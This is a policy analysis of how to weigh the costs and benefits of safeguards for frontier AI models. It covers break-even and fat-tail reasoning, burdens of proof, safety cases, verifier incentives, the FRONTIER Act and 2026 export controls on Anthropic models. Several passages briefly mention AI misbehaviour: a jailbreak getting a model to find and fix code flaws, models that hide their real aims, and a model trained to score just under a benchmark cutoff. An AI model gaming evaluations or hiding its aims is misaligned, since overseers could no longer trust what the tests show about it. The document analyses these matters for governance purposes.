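### One safeguard, four tests

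A hypothetical safeguard costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an AI-enabled attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The attack would kill 1,000 people in one version of the case and a million in the other. Each death prevented is valued at $13 million, slightly less than the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life.

If 1,000 lives are at stake, the safeguard prevents an expected 0.5 deaths a year, which is worth $6.5 million. The benefit rises to 500 expected deaths prevented a year, worth $6.5 billion, if a million lives are at stake.

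| Test | 1,000 deaths | 1 million deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost-benefit analysis | safeguard not required | safeguard required |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 10 | not required, because the most the developer must spend is $65 million | required |
| Extended F-N limit, slope −1 | no release: risk is 100 times the limit, or 50 times with the safeguard | no release: 100,000 times, or 50,000 times with the safeguard |
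| FRONTIER Act balance | not required if the model's benefits exceed $13 million a year | not required if they exceed $13 billion a year |

In the smaller case the cost is about 31 times the benefit, so the developer could omit the safeguard even under a disproportion factor of 30. Yet the F-N limit would still prohibit releasing the model. If the model brought the public $5 billion a year, the public would lose all of that to avoid one expected death. Anyone who trusts the probability estimate will find this hard to defend, though it is easier to defend if the true chance could be 1 in 10.

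With a million deaths at stake, the usual tests all require the developer to add the safeguard, and the FRONTIER Act's balance looks weakest. Suppose the model's benefits are $20 billion a year. They outweigh the $13 billion of expected harm, so the developer passes the Act's test without spending anything, even though spending $200 million on the safeguard would have removed $6.5 billion of that harm.

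### How likely would it have to be?

All these results depend on knowing that the safeguard cuts the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and a regulator usually won't know that. *Break-even analysis* starts from the cost and works out how much a safeguard would have to reduce the probability in order to pay for itself:

break-even reduction = yearly cost ÷ (deaths × value per death prevented)

For the $200 million safeguard, this gives:

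| Deaths in the attack | Break-even reduction in yearly probability |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1.5 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1.5 in 100,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 520 million |

A safeguard can't remove more risk than the model creates, so the cost in the first row is justified only if the model has at least a 1.5% chance each year of causing a 1,000-death attack, or about one attack every 65 years. A regulator who finds that implausible can drop the safeguard without settling on a probability. For 100,000 deaths, forecasts of epidemics support the safeguard. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that models as good as top virologists would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic by 1.2 percentage points, 78 times the break-even figure. The safeguard would be worth its cost even if it removed only a fiftieth of that increase.

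American regulators have used the method when they couldn't predict how much harm a rule would prevent. Circular A-4, the White House manual for regulatory analysis, recommends it as "threshold" analysis. The Department of Homeland Security used it for counterterrorism rules, including requirements for airline passenger data and secure identity cards. The Justice Department used it in 2012 for a rule to prevent rape in prisons.

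Break-even analysis works well when the break-even figure is obviously too high or obviously achievable. It is much less useful for the last row of the table, because nobody has a sensible way to judge whether a filter reduces the chance of human extinction by 1 in 520 million, and anyone who wants the filter can always say it might.

### When the largest disasters dominate the sum

The invented case had only one size of disaster, but a real model could contribute to disasters of many sizes, and the total expected harm may depend mostly on the largest. Suppose, in another invented example, that an attack that kills ten times as many people is only five times as rare, and that the $200 million safeguard halves the chance of an attack of any size.

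| Deaths | Yearly chance | Expected deaths | Value of the safeguard, counting up to this row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | $7 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 | $20 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 4 | $46 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 125,000 | 8 | $98 million |
| 10 million | 1 in 625,000 | 16 | $202 million |
| 100 million | 1 in 3.1 million | 32 | $410 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 15.6 million | 64 | $826 million |

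An analyst will reject the safeguard if the list stops at a million deaths but narrowly accept it if the list continues to ten million, because the last row accounts for half of all the expected deaths. Statisticians call such a distribution *fat-tailed*, because extreme outcomes become rarer too slowly to ignore. If each tenfold increase in deaths made an attack 100 times as rare, the whole list would add up to 1.1 expected deaths and it would hardly matter where the analyst stopped.

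The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate change has a fat tail because there is too little experience of extreme warming to rule out enormous losses. He combined this with a common assumption in economics, that each lost dollar hurts more as people get poorer, without limit as their income approaches zero. Together, these imply that the expected loss is infinite and that society should be willing to give up almost everything to reduce the risk slightly. Weitzman didn't recommend that. He noted that any real calculation needs a cap on the loss, that the result depends heavily on the cap the analyst chooses, and that the data can't be used to determine the right one.

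William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result depends on special assumptions about both the tail and people's preferences. It implies that a society would spend nearly all its income to avoid even a tiny chance of ruin, and no society behaves that way. Robert Pindyck added that the infinity disappears once the loss has a limit, and that a thin-tailed risk can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. He also pointed out that climate change is one of several possible catastrophes, and a society can't spend most of its income on each of them.

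These replies avoid an infinite expected loss, but much of the problem remains for AI. A disaster can't kill more than the eight billion people now alive, so the expected number of deaths is finite, but it may still come mostly from the rows with the least evidence. Benefits could have a fat tail too, if there is a small chance that a model helps to end most disease. A verifier could at least calculate the balance with and without the most extreme outcomes on each side. If the verdict changes, everyone can see which guess it depends on.

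### Putting a price on extinction

At $13 million each, the lives of eight billion people are worth $104 quadrillion, nearly 900 years of the world's economic output. Richard Posner, the judge who championed Hand's formula, put the figure far lower, at $600 trillion, in a 2004 book on catastrophes. To pay for itself, the $200 million safeguard would have to cut the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 520 million under the first figure, or by 1 in 3 million under Posner's.

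Neither figure has a sound basis. The value of a statistical life puts a price on small risks of death, and hardly anyone would accept $13 million for certain death. Extinction would also prevent future people from living. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a death 500 years from now counts for about 1/20,000 of a death today, so future generations hardly affect the total. Without discounting, they could dominate it, because they could outnumber everyone alive today many times over. Philosophers also disagree about whether their never existing would be a loss.

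In a 2024 paper, the economist Charles Jones asked what risk of extinction people would accept in return for much faster economic growth, which let him avoid setting a price. Under one standard assumption about how people value extra income, they would accept about a one-in-three chance. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster as people get richer, they would accept only a few percent. They would accept considerably more if AI also lengthened their lives, because they would then be weighing the risk of death against a longer life. Economists can't measure these preferences nearly well enough to tell whether a third or a few percent is closer to the truth.

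Instead of weighing extinction against a model's benefits, a legislature could set a maximum probability for it, as HSE's top band does for risks to individual workers. That maximum would be as debatable as any price put on extinction, but a developer couldn't justify exceeding it by forecasting larger benefits. This seems better when the developer makes the forecast.

### Benefits that may never arrive

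A model's revenue understates its benefits, because many users would have paid more than they did and some of the gain goes to people who never use the model, such as the patients of a doctor who does. But the total value people get from the model overstates the benefit of releasing it, because they could get some of that value from existing models. If people would get $30 billion a year of value from a new model and $28 billion from the models they already have, releasing it adds $2 billion a year, and a three-month delay costs about $500 million. Developers already count only the marginal risk of a model, so to be consistent they should count only its marginal benefit too.

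Speculative benefits need a probability, which the FRONTIER Act's definition calls for. A developer might hope that its model will find a cure for a disease that kills 600,000 people a year, a year sooner than anyone else would. If the chance of success is 1 in 100, the expected benefit is 6,000 lives, which is more than the 1,000 expected deaths a year in the million-death version of the invented case. At 1 in 10,000, it is only 60. Break-even analysis shows that the cure would justify one year of that risk if its chance of success were at least 1 in 600. It would be unfair for a developer to rely on a 1-in-600 chance of a cure while dismissing a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack as speculation.

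It also matters whether the benefit requires a public release. If a few hundred vetted medical researchers could find a cure with private access to the model, that is a good reason to give them access, but not a reason to release the model publicly.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

Economists often defend adding up gains and losses by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. In the million-death case, the expected harm is $13 billion a year, or about $1.60 for each person on Earth, so a developer whose model is worth $20 billion to its users could in principle pay everyone for the risk. But no developer does this, and nobody can compensate the people an attack kills. Wright made the same objection to Hand's formula.

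National accounting makes the imbalance worse. Circular A-4 tells agencies to focus on effects on people in the United States and to report foreign effects separately. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If a pandemic's million victims were spread evenly around the world, about 40,000 would be American, and the safeguard's value would fall from $6.5 billion to $260 million, barely enough to cover its cost. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't limit the victims to Americans, so a verifier could count all of them. However, the bill doesn't require the verifier to weigh how the gains and losses are shared.

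### Weights that nobody can recall

Misjudging the costs and benefits is much more serious once a developer has published a model's weights, because it can no longer switch the model off. The FRONTIER Act gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. But the Act's emergency orders would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could apparently keep using them.

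The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible decision has an extra disadvantage when better information is on the way, because it removes the chance to act on that information. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring $1 billion a year for three years but has a 10% chance of causing $20 billion of harm, and that a year of study would reveal whether the harm would occur.

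- Publishing now brings $3 billion of benefits and $2 billion of expected harm, a net gain of $1 billion.
- Waiting a year, and publishing only if the study finds no danger, brings a 90% chance of $2 billion, a net gain of $1.8 billion.

Publishing now passes the FRONTIER Act's balancing test, but waiting is nearly twice as good. The test doesn't reflect this because it compares publishing only with not publishing, and leaves out publishing later. Waiting also does permanent harm, since a patient who dies during the delay would not benefit from a cure found afterwards. Waiting is better only if the study might detect the danger. Otherwise, the developer would lose a year of benefits and face the same decision again.

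### If rivals go ahead anyway

If a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway, holding a model back prevents less harm, but the public also loses fewer benefits. Suppose a model has $10 billion of benefits and $13 billion of expected harm, and there is a 90% chance that a rival will release an equivalent at about the same time. Holding the model back then prevents only $1.3 billion of expected harm, but the public also loses only $1 billion of expected benefits, because there is a 90% chance that it will get the same benefits from the rival. The model still fails the test because competition reduces the harm prevented and the benefits lost in the same proportion. The developer's main loss from holding back is its share of the market.

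The case for releasing a model is stronger when a rival is more careless. A company with good safeguards might reduce accidents by drawing users away from a company with poor ones, since a misbehaving model does more damage when more people rely on it. This doesn't help much against terrorists, who can still choose the careless company's model.

Individual safeguards are also less effective when attackers can switch to another company's model. In the million-death case, if switching undid 80% of the safeguard's effect, its value would fall from $6.5 billion to $1.3 billion, still more than six times its cost. Its value would fall below its cost only if switching undid more than about 97% of the effect. So a developer that cites its competitors as a reason to skip a safeguard should have to estimate how much of the effect switching would undo.

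A rule that covers every developer removes most of the difficulty, and an agreement among developers could too. Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote their states' frontier AI laws, ask the leading companies to pace development together until safety research catches up (Office of Sen. Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). They want independent verification, which matters because each company would gain by continuing in secret while the others slowed down. Competitors who agree to hold back products would also have to worry about antitrust law.

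Neither an American law nor a pact among American companies would bind a developer abroad. If the American companies were six months ahead, they could all take three months to finish a better filter and keep half their lead. A two-year pause would prevent much less harm, because foreign models would catch up after six months.

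## Who must prove that a risk is acceptable, and to whom

A model's benefits, its expected harm and the effect of a rival's release are all estimates, and the developer supplies most of them. When these estimates are too weak to convince a skeptic, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. American regulators, British employers and drug companies bear that burden in different ways, so the same evidence could allow a product to be sold under one system but not under another.

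### Forty novices, three burdens

In an invented trial, 40 novices spend eight weeks attempting the laboratory steps for making a virus. Four of the 20 with a new model finish, compared with one of the 20 with only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favor about one time in six. The true success rate with the model could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The threshold derived earlier from forecasters' estimates was 15%, so the trial can't show whether the true rate is above or below it.

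An American agency that wanted to ban the model under a law like TSCA would need substantial evidence, which is a lower standard than showing that the danger is more likely than not. But a court that rejected a cancer estimate based on 240 rats would probably not accept a trial of four novices as enough. The model would then stay on sale while the agency ran a larger trial.

If Britain's workplace safety law covered AI models, section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 would require the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Health and Safety Executive calls this a "reverse burden", because prosecutors normally have to prove the facts beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors must still prove a risk of injury before the burden passes to the employer, but they need not identify what the employer did wrong. WLR Daily's *R v Chargot (trading as Contract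 Services) and others* (2008) reports that the House of Lords held this in a case about a driver who died when his dumper truck tipped over.

The developer would have its best chance at that first stage, because the trial might not prove that the model adds any risk. If prosecutors got past it, the developer would have to show that the burden of adding each missing safeguard was grossly disproportionate to the risk. It would probably fail to show this for a cheap filter. It would need a reliable estimate of the risk to show it for a three-month delay, and it doesn't have one, so a court could convict it.

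According to Hansard for 18 February 1975, a minister justified putting the burden of proof on defendants on the ground that they should already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty. In *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), the Court of Appeal found this reverse burden justified, partly because employers choose to enter a regulated business and are in charge of it. Both reasons apply well to AI developers, who know what their safeguards cost and how they trained their models.

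A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it in the United States, and an applicant for a nuclear license has a similar burden. Gaps in the evidence count against the applicant. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held up approval of thalidomide because the company had too little evidence that it was safe. She was worried about nerve damage, and doctors discovered only later that the drug caused severe birth defects. If the FDA had needed to prove the drug dangerous, it would have had little evidence to use.

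Under a drug-style rule, the developer would have to run another trial before release. If two of 40 new novices succeeded with the model, that trial alone would support 95% confidence that the success rate was below 15%. But the two trials together would have six successes among 60 novices, which raises the upper limit to about 19%. The regulator would need to see every trial, because otherwise a developer could repeat small ones until it got a good result.

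| System | Who must prove what | Result on the first trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American ban | the regulator must support the ban with substantial evidence | model stays on sale |
| British duty | prosecutors must prove a risk, then the developer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more | model stays on sale, but the developer risks conviction |
| Drug-style approval | the developer must show safety before release | no release |

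Drug-style approval makes sense when a mistaken release would be much worse than a mistaken delay. But the harm from delay is easy to overlook, because nobody can identify the patients whom a delayed drug or model would have saved.

### Claim, argument, evidence

Companies that must prove safety in advance often use a *safety case*, which uses an argument to connect a claim of safety to the evidence for it. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

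The *claim* might be that a model will not help novices make viruses while it runs on the developer's servers with its filter on. The *evidence* might be a laboratory trial and a record of 15,000 failed attempts to get past the filter. The *argument* explains why that evidence supports the claim. It would have to show, for example, that the novices in the trial were about as capable as likely attackers and that the filter covers all the model's traffic.

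A good safety case also includes a search for reasons it might be wrong, which engineers call *defeaters*. For example, an attacker may have a year to practice rather than the eight weeks the novices had. The filter may also not cover everyone, as when Anthropic's did not cover its contractors for a time. The author has to answer each defeater or admit that it remains open, so that whoever approves the system knows what risk they are accepting.

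Feakins and colleagues think that the safety cases researchers have proposed for frontier AI fall short of established practice. Their main complaint is that, under most proposals, developers start too late, gathering evidence about a finished model and arguing that it is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers base their safety case on engineering decisions made throughout a plane's development, not on the fact that it didn't crash in testing, and they keep the case up to date until the plane goes out of service. An AI developer doing the same would record what it did about dangerous material in the training data, and why.

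Feakins and colleagues also find missing arguments. In one published framework, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. They also criticize other researchers for implying that a company's safety culture matters only for less capable systems, since a powerful and opaque model may need a careful organization even more.

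These criticisms seem fair for the research they cover, but they apply less to Anthropic's August risk report, because it used evidence about training as well as tests of finished models. The aircraft comparison is also limited, because engineers have a good idea of how a stronger wing changes the chance of failure, whereas an AI developer could document every training decision and still not know how most of them affected the risk.

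The paper sketches a safety case for two dangers, models that hide their real aims and models that help make weapons. It divides the controls into those used during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research on various systems, so nobody yet knows whether a developer could complete such a case for one real model.

Feakins and colleagues recommend the British ALARP principle for deciding how much risk may remain. They note that if a model has even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity appears infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem by letting a company stop when the cost of further safeguards would be grossly disproportionate. It is hard to see how, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. Giving extinction a finite value makes the test usable but very demanding. If each life is valued at $13 million and safeguards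 are required until their cost exceeds 10 times their benefit, a company would have to spend up to about $1 billion on a safeguard that cut the chance of extinction by one in a billion.

### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

People who set out to prove that a system is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

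The best-known support for this worry is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 shortly after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod with the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years. In his 2009 review of the disaster, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have caught the danger. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had not checked the work properly. Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

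Feakins and colleagues call this kind of failure "paper safety". They reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case is itself a way of collecting evidence about risks, as long as the work begins early in development. The Nimrod's safety case should have worked this way, but its writers produced a paper exercise even though their country had decades of experience with safety cases. AI developers have much less experience and only months between models.

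Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents called "risk cases", so that authors would look for danger. Some AI researchers want a regulator to read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. Neither point rules out that a second document, written to challenge the first, would reveal risks the first had missed. It would probably work best if someone outside the developer wrote it.

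### Who judges the argument

A court that rules after an accident has no stake in the product and can see what went wrong, but its ruling comes too late to protect the victims. A regulator can make a rule beforehand and apply it to every company, but it may need years to do so, as EPA does for chemicals, and it may know less about models than the companies do. A developer knows the most and can decide within a day, but it has a strong financial interest in approving its own model.

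California's SB 53 lets developers decide whether a risk is acceptable but allows government bodies to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, presents this as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. But checking a claim doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. If a company truthfully reported that it tolerates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe, the state could only confirm that the report was true.

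The FRONTIER Act would give the job to licensed outside verifiers, at least for the largest developers. Under the text that the US House of Representatives published in July, an applicant for a license sends the Commerce Department a plan describing its methods. The department can grant the license only if it finds that the plan is adequate and the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

A verifier must report at least every six months, to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hold back a bad report. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier has another week to say whether that is enough. If new information invalidates an earlier favorable finding, the verifier has a week to report it.

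A verifier loses its license if its methods become obsolete or something compromises its independence. It also loses the license if a model it verified fails the bill's test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing.

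No clause in the bill specifies what a verifier should conclude from evidence as limited as the trial of 40 novices. But the bill requires enough mitigation to "ensure" that benefits outweigh risk, which suggests that doubt should count against the developer.

### The verifier's client

Each developer would hire its own verifier. Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year from each of three developers. A damning report might cost it one client, and with it $20 million a year. A falsely favorable report costs it nothing unless someone finds out, in which case it loses its license and all $60 million a year. If the chance of discovery is 1 in 50, the expected loss from a false report is only $1.2 million a year, far less than the loss of a client. An honest report becomes the better financial choice only when the chance of discovery is above 1 in 3.

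The bill contains some protection against this. The Commerce Department must write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers and may order extra assessments to reproduce their findings, which would make faulty findings more likely to be discovered. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how independent the verifiers are. But verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Fear of damages would therefore do little to keep them honest, and most of the pressure would have to come from the risk of losing their licenses.

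An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a stronger arrangement. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

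Random assignment would work less well with only a handful of developers and verifiers, because a verifier that offended one developer might be assigned to it again the next year. But Congress could easily adopt the central fund and the rechecks.

### A license without a published standard

In 2026 the Trump administration began to control the release of frontier models without a licensing law. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested approving models the way the FDA approves medicines, but industry and some people in the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. President Trump's order of 2 June instead called for a voluntary framework. Officials would develop a classified benchmark to identify the models it covered, and developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before release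 to other partners. The order stated that it did not impose a mandatory license.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It says the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It adds that other companies' models could do the same.

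That is Anthropic's account. A senior official blamed the restrictions on the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then OpenAI had agreed, at the government's request, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it got approval for a broad launch in July.

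In *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it. Conner had made the argument at greater length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could use secret criteria to favor one company or political party. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes a de facto preapproval regime, so the administration's political opponents aren't the only ones using the label.

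OpenAI's actions two weeks after it saw what had happened to Anthropic are the best evidence for calling this a licensing system, though one order and one request may seem too little to justify the label. Lawfare also points out that "voluntary" looks different to a company whose customer is the federal government.

In practice, the developer bore the burden of proof, as a drug company does for a new drug. But a drug company knows which trials it has to run, whereas Anthropic had to satisfy officials without a written account of what worried them. The two explanations also imply different remedies, since a better filter would fix a jailbreak but might not restore trust.

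The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would put more of the burden on the government. The Secretary of Commerce would have to give written reasons and, unless the danger was too urgent, let the developer respond and fix the problem first. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days.

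The bill would also make these orders the only way the government could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration might still be able to use export controls if it gave another reason, such as keeping technology away from foreign rivals.

### Speed limits and careful driving

Lawyers distinguish precise *rules*, such as a speed limit, from vague *standards*, such as a duty to drive carefully. The events of June show why companies often want rules, which let them find out beforehand what they may do and require officials to treat similar companies alike. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the administration's case-by-case interventions as a "shadow AI policy" that creates major uncertainty.

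Due process also limits how vague a law can be. American courts strike down criminal laws that leave people guessing at their meaning, and they are especially strict about licenses to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and that a court must decide quickly.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections. If courts did treat weights as speech, the government might have to prove that publishing them was dangerous. It might then be unconstitutional to make developers prove that weights are safe before publishing them, as drug makers must do for new drugs, even though publishing weights is the one kind of release that nobody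 can undo.

The case for a standard over a fixed rule is that a standard adapts and is harder to game. Suppose a rule blocked any model that scored above 80% on a virology test. A developer could train a dangerous model to score 79%. The rule could also block a model that scored well but gave novices no real help in a laboratory. Under a duty to avoid unreasonable risk, a court could consider evidence beyond the score in both cases.

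The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the choice between a rule and a standard depends largely on how often the law will apply. A good rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, so rules suit situations that occur often and resemble one another, such as driving on a public road. Only a few dozen frontier models come out each year, each able to do things the last one couldn't, so Kaplow's reasoning favors a standard for them. But a developer that misjudges a vague standard could cause a catastrophe before any court corrects the mistake.

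### Codes that shift the burden

British safety law combines a broad duty to do what is reasonably practicable with codes of practice that explain what the duty means for particular hazards. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) approves these codes. Under section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, breaking a code is not itself an offense. But if prosecutors prove that a company departed from a relevant provision, the court treats the company as having failed its duty on that point unless the company shows that it met the duty in another way. HSE tells companies that following a code is enough to comply with the law on the matters the code covers.

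This would help with the trial of 40 novices. Suppose a code required a filter whenever a trial gave a model to at least 20 novices and more than 15% of them succeeded. Four of the 20 novices given the model succeeded (20%), so the developer would have to install the filter or prove that something else worked just as well. Nobody would have to establish whether the true success rate was 6% or 44%, and the developer would know what it had to do as soon as the trial ended.

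Proving that a developer had departed from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI would be harder, because each developer chooses its own risk tiers and safety margin.

A code can also go out of date, as the deafened knitting workers in *Baker* found. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. Each verifier would still write its own plan for judging whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, so a developer could look for the most lenient verifier. A single code for all verifiers would prevent that, but the people writing it would need to understand frontier models, and many people with that knowledge work for the developers or soon will. Two contributors to Carnegie's report on SB 53 have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.
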